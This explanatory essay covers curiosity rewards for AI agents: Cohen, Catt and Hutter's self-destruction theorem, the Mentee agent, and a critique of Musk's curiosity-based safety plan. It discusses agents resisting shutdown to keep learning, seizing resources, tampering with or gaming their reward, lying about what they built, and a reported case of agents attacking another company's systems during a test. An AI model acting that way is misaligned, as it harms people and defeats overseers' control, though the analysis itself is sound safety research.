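Rewarding prediction error led the scheduler to spend half its training on noise, and the hidden-test reward beat it in every run. But the hidden-test reward was only 1.1 percentage points better than choosing at random. Even a scheduler that knew which puzzles were learnable did just 1.5 points better than random choice, so the experiment left little room for any curiosity reward to help. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module spent less time on random grids than the hidden-test reward did and still produced a worse model, so a learner has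 to choose well among the puzzles it can learn as well as avoid noise.

Loss can fall without the model getting more answers right. In a separate check, Mittal and Gupta rescaled the confidence of a model's predictions without changing which answer it ranked first, and the loss changed while accuracy stayed the same. An overconfident agent could therefore earn some reward just by becoming less confident. Better calibration does improve compression, but it may not be the improvement the designers wanted.

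### What the test leaves out

Mittal and Gupta describe their result as a condition on measurement and explicitly say it is not a safety guarantee. The result assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the test. An agent with a delusion box could overwrite the score before receiving it, and the proof would then apply to a score the agent no longer receives.

Even a perfectly protected test shows only that the agent has learned, not whether anyone wanted it to learn those things or to learn them in that way. Suppose the hidden test for a household robot consists of photographs of kitchens. The robot earns the same reward for learning what cupboards contain whether it opens them one at a time or empties them all onto the floor. If the designers also want the floor kept clear, they need to add another reward or a rule.

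Designers use curiosity rewards partly because they cannot list in advance everything worth discovering, but a fixed test rewards only knowledge that improves predictions of the data they thought to include. If the test covered only kitchens, a robot that found an unfamiliar insect in the cellar would get no reward for studying it unless this also improved its predictions about kitchens. The total reward is also finite, so the agent's curiosity ends once its model predicts the test data as well as it can.

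The designers could keep adding items from the agent's discoveries. Each addition would raise the loss, and subtracting that increase from the agent's reward would discourage it from finding anything new. If the designers ignored the increase, an agent that could influence the additions would again earn reward from data that have a high loss when added and a low loss later, and it could offer them an encrypted stream.

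## Dangers to the agent and to people

An agent can harm itself or the people around it while learning what its designers intended. For example, a robot can learn that a staircase is dangerous by falling down it. In the video games where researchers test curiosity rewards, such mistakes do little harm because the game starts again. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning similarly assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake.

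### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study asymptotically optimal agents such as Inq, whose performance approaches the best still achievable from their current position in any computable environment. They conclude that if the environment keeps offering such an agent ways to destroy itself, the agent will eventually either do so or lose the ability to.

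The theorem covers any event E, not only destruction. It relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of its future rewards, does too. The assumption is that no course of action in the true environment makes this value approach 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward repeatedly, but it can never secure near-maximum rewards permanently.

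The theorem also requires that E stay within reach. More precisely, a recognisable situation must recur without end, and a fixed plan of k steps, started from that situation, must cause E with probability at least ε, where ε is above zero. For example, a robot might pass the top of a staircase every day, and walking three steps straight ahead from there might have a 1 per cent chance of wrecking it.

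Under these conditions, E either happens or stops being within reach, with probability 1. When E is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer reach it "incapacitated". A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. But in the real world, a person can do serious harm with just a pen, so an agent with no means of self-destruction left must have lost most of its other abilities too.

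A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that approach the optimum only on average over time. For these agents, either E happens or the share of time in which it could happen shrinks toward zero.

E can be any event, including the robot injuring a child. If the robot keeps getting recognisable opportunities to do this, the theorem implies that it eventually will.

### Why the agent cannot leave a plan untried

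To prove this, suppose the agent tries some plan in a recurring situation n times and then never again. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the agent carried out the plan once more, and then give the maximum reward forever. This environment is also computable, so the agent must become optimal in it too.

But the agent never makes the extra attempt, so its experiences and actions are the same in both environments. In the second environment, a value of 1 is available every time the situation recurs, while the No Heaven Assumption keeps the agent's value below 1 by some margin. The agent therefore never becomes optimal there, which contradicts its guarantee, so it must try the plan infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans of several steps, one step at a time.

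If each of N separate attempts has at least a probability ε of causing E, the probability that E never happens is at most

(1 − ε)ᴺ,

which shrinks to zero as N grows. With ε = 0.01, it is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and did not test it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent in the same position would have to jump to find out, even if flying seemed unlikely.

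### Agents that give up exploring

The result covers Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, the three designs that Cohen and colleagues consider most interesting. All three try everything, even in environments that violate the No Heaven Assumption. Thompson sampling has no curiosity reward, so the danger comes from the guarantee of optimality, regardless of how the agent explores.

AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that can choose between two actions. Action A always pays 0.5. Action B pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to B never paying and 1/4 to B paying from the start, and it discounts by 0.9 per step. Trying B once at the beginning and returning to A if it fails is worth

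0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is better than the 0.5 from always choosing A. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that B will never pay. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent chooses A forever. If B starts paying at step 150, the agent will never find out.

Cohen and colleagues regard this caution as reasonable in a dangerous world. It means giving up the guarantee, but that is a smaller loss than it sounds, because the guarantee has to hold in every computable environment, including contrived ones where an action that has repeatedly harmed the agent eventually brings a huge reward. The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent would be destroyed, which might be long after any real machine has worn out. None of the curious game-playing agents has such a guarantee either. Still, the result shows that no exploration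 method, however clever, can learn everything about an arbitrary dangerous environment by itself and remain intact.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person or an older program that its designers trust. Mentee usually takes the actions with the highest expected reward. The rest of the time, it hands control to the mentor and observes. It uses a rule very similar to Inq's, so it is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's behaviour.

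Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The second result matters because an agent that deferred forever would match its mentor but take up all the mentor's time and never do better. Mentee stops asking, as Inq stops exploring, because its initial uncertainty is finite. By then it can predict the results of both its own policy and the mentor's, and it would switch to the mentor's if that were better. The proof assumes that the agent effectively looks only a limited distance ahead and that the mentor's true policy is among those the agent considers.

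The test of Mentee used a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than the mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, and it deferred to the mentor in only about 7 per cent of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The test favoured Mentee because its mentor knew where the traps were, while the other agents could learn this only by stepping into one, but supplying such information is the purpose of a mentor.

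The proof does not make Mentee safe overall, because the agent may still misjudge an unfamiliar situation while pursuing reward and walk into a trap that its mentor would have avoided. Cohen and colleagues consider it better for the mentor to block risky actions where the mentor can recognise them. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one.

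Other researchers have tried penalising risk, having the agent explore in simulation, or allowing only actions that it can probably undo. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child. Parents keep the surroundings safe enough that a child who explores them may break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

### Curiosity among lava and ice

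A designer without a mentor can try to build some caution into the intrinsic reward. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested this in a grid with walls, fatal lava and slippery ice, where the agent could not control which tile it reached next. The agent started in a corner behind a bottleneck of walls and lava. It could reach the larger area beyond by a short route over the ice or a longer, more reliable one.

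Researchers compared rewards for novelty, information gain and empowerment (control over what happens next). They also combined the last two by adding or multiplying them. In the first simulation, the agent knew its exact position and did five runs of 10,000 steps with each reward.

- The agent rewarded for information gain explored most thoroughly, but it often slipped into the lava while trying to predict its movements on the ice.
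- The agent rewarded for empowerment never died, because it stayed where it started.
- The agent rewarded for the sum explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it recognised that it had little control there. It discovered more states per death.

Information gain from irreducible noise fades only gradually, which helps explain the information-seeking agent's deaths. Its world model was set to learn a predictable tile from very few visits, but the odds of slipping in each direction on the ice take many visits to estimate, so the ice remained relatively informative for a long time. The agent also had little reason to avoid dying, because death only ended an episode. An agent that expected death to end all its learning would have more reason to take the long way round.

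The second simulation used Dreamer, an agent that learns its own representation of the world from images, and ran for a million steps. Here the agent rewarded for empowerment explored its corner room but did not get through the bottleneck. Combining the rewards still helped, though less clearly.

An empowerment reward protects the agent by discouraging it from entering places it cannot control. It does not protect anyone else, and an agent that gains control over people would score higher, other things being equal.

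### The claim that a curious AI would protect people

Some people, most famously Elon Musk, expect curiosity itself to make a powerful AI safe. In July 2023 Musk launched the company xAI to build an artificial general intelligence with the purpose, Fortune (2023) reported, of "just trying to understand the universe". Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his reasoning. Musk argued that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, but that a maximally curious AI would favour people of its own accord because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

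Musk gave a fuller version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that an AI has to be curious and has to exist to understand the universe, so it should want intelligence to spread and survive. It would also want to understand what becomes of humanity, and would find it "much less interesting to eliminate humanity than to see humanity grow and prosper". In his view, eliminating people would free only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose the information that people would have produced. He noted that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set aside protected areas for them. He called all this a matter of probabilities and did not expect people to control an AI much more intelligent than themselves.

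He repeated the central claim in a July 2026 interview with The Economist. According to a transcript by Cockatoo, he named truth-seeking and curiosity as most important for AI safety and said of an AI with those qualities, "I think it will foster humanity." Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of his October conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, gives the same two qualities as his first principle.

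By December, however, Musk wanted AI to have more than curiosity. He told Tablet magazine that he would like to "imbue AI with those values", meaning American values such as freedom of thought and action (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God*, 2026). In Huxiu's translation of that interview (2026), one suggested objective is to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. An AI with that objective would have a reason to look after people even if they did not satisfy its curiosity, but its designers would again have to choose whose values to give it.

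Schmidhuber's theory only partly supports Musk's claim. His agent might stay interested in people for a long time, since Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect living things to keep yielding discoveries. But they expect the same of the weather, and a scientist can study a storm without caring what happens to it. Schmidhuber himself warned against running a fully general PowerPlay on networked computers, rather than relying on curiosity to protect people.

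### Interest without care

Alexander's main objection is that being interesting to an AI would not protect people. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Even if it created a happy society to see what would happen, it would eventually learn the answer and want to try something else, as scientists have done with colonies of contented rats.

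A defender of Musk's argument could reply that fruit flies are easily replaced, whereas there is only one human civilisation. An AI that wanted to know how this civilisation would develop without interference would have to leave it alone, as biologists sometimes leave a remote forest undisturbed. This gives the AI a good reason not to destroy humanity, but a much weaker reason to prevent a famine, because a famine is part of the history it wants to observe. An AI that preferred experiments to observation would have no reason to avoid interfering.

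Alexander thinks that a curious AI might not need living people. It could scan people, kill them and study simulations, perhaps crude ones that ignore most of what people are like. But a simulation can be wrong, and an AI that had killed the people it scanned could no longer check the simulation against them. How much this would protect people depends on how much error the AI would tolerate and how much it would learn from checking.

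The comparison with Mars leaves out the most important alternatives. In the podcast interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that people may be more interesting than rocks without being the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms. An agent that maximises curiosity reward would keep people only if it expected to learn more from them than from the best other use of the resources they need. Musk's answer is that those resources are a minuscule part of what an AI could have. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that spared it would give up very little compared with what it could get elsewhere. But a strict maximiser would still take that last billionth unless keeping people brought it more reward. In an AI's early years, nearly all the resources within its reach would also be on Earth.

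Musk has suggested another reason for an AI to keep people around that does not depend on finding them interesting. He argued in the Tablet interview that people could act as a safeguard if advanced digital systems proved fragile, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026). This reason would hold only while the AI needed a backup and could not build a better one.

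Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), goes further and reads Musk as content with a future without people, provided that the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Musk told Patel that he is "very pro-human" and wants people to be "along for the ride". But the goal he gives the AI, spreading intelligence through the universe, does not require people, so his wish to include them must come from something else.

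### Training for the intended curiosity

Alexander also doubts that anyone could train an AI to have a particular kind of curiosity. Suppose trainers reward an AI for acting curious, and it goes on to discover ruined cities and send probes to distant moons. Several different goals could lead to this behaviour. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and it could eventually do best by emptying the solar system so that there was nothing left to be uncertain about. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and prevent people from having children because children would complicate its picture of the world.

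One answer, used by Schmidhuber and most researchers who work on games, is to calculate the reward from a formula instead of judging which actions look curious. The designers then know exactly what they are rewarding. But Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to have a "superstimulus", something people would find very boring that scores extremely well. Static is a superstimulus for an agent rewarded for surprise, and Yudkowsky's encrypted stream is one for an agent rewarded for compression progress. Designers who know the formula also cannot be sure what the trained agent will pursue in situations unlike its training.

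Alexander acknowledges that this difficulty affects any goal and that Musk's company is no worse placed than others to deal with it. When Patel asked how xAI would prevent reward hacking, Musk described tools for tracing a model's errors to their origin and said that reality is the best verifier, since a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel replied that an AI could obey the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it had built. Accurate beliefs also do not guarantee good aims. Patel pointed to physicists who did excellent science for the Nazi and Soviet governments, and Musk answered that they were trapped in those systems.

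In its 2026 prospectus, which describes its model Grok, SpaceX defines truth-seeking as the relentless pursuit of what is objectively true. This definition covers how a model should form its beliefs, but not which facts it should try to discover or what it may do to discover them.

Musk also argued for curiosity on the grounds that a model trained to be good may flip into its opposite, a hypothesis called the Waluigi effect. Alexander sees little evidence for it. He adds that if it were true, a curious AI could flip too, and replace cities with moon dust because it preferred boring things.

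He would rather begin with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas an AI built to be maximally curious might ignore the order to stop. A maximally curious AI would also be hard to test through ordinary work, because it might find insects more interesting. Musk would presumably reply that nobody can give orders indefinitely to something vastly more intelligent, so its values matter more in the end. That is a reason to work on values before people lose control, but it does not show that curiosity is the right value.

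### Resources and survival

A curious AI could also harm people without taking any interest in them, because more energy, computers and instruments would let it learn more. Alexander's example is an AI that takes the Earth apart to build a huge particle accelerator. The agent also has a reason to resist being switched off, since it would learn nothing afterwards. Musk accepts this premise when he says, "You can't understand the universe if you don't exist." Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent likewise has to protect its own code.

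The incentive is stronger the further ahead the agent looks. Suppose it learns a fixed number of bits per day and could learn ten times as many with more computers, but would learn nothing while it acquired them. If it discounts future learning by a factor of 0.999 per day, the total value of that learning equals 1,000 days at the present rate. Spending 100 days on acquiring the computers raises this to about 9,050 days, and acquiring them increases the total as long as it takes less than about 2,300 days. With a discount factor of 0.9, that limit falls to about 22 days.

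This is compatible with the theorem about self-destruction, because the theorem covers agents whose guarantee requires them to keep trying every plan. An agent that simply maximises its future learning will avoid a danger it already understands, but it can still blunder into dangers it does not know about. It could therefore be careless with its own safety at first and very protective of it later.

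Resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, not just curiosity. An agent rewarded for opening a door must also survive until the door is open, but that task can be finished, whereas a curious agent may always have more to learn. The argument that a curious agent would seize resources also assumes that the agent plans well and knows that seizing them would work. The game-playing agents in the experiments could not acquire more computers, so their results are not evidence for or against this argument.

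METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. No known source reports that those agents were trained with a curiosity reward, so the incident is only an analogy for what a curiosity-driven agent might do.

Designers could weaken the incentive by capping the total curiosity reward an agent can earn, as a fixed hidden test does. More computers could then help the agent reach the cap sooner but could not raise it, and once the agent had reached the cap, it would earn no more curiosity reward by surviving.
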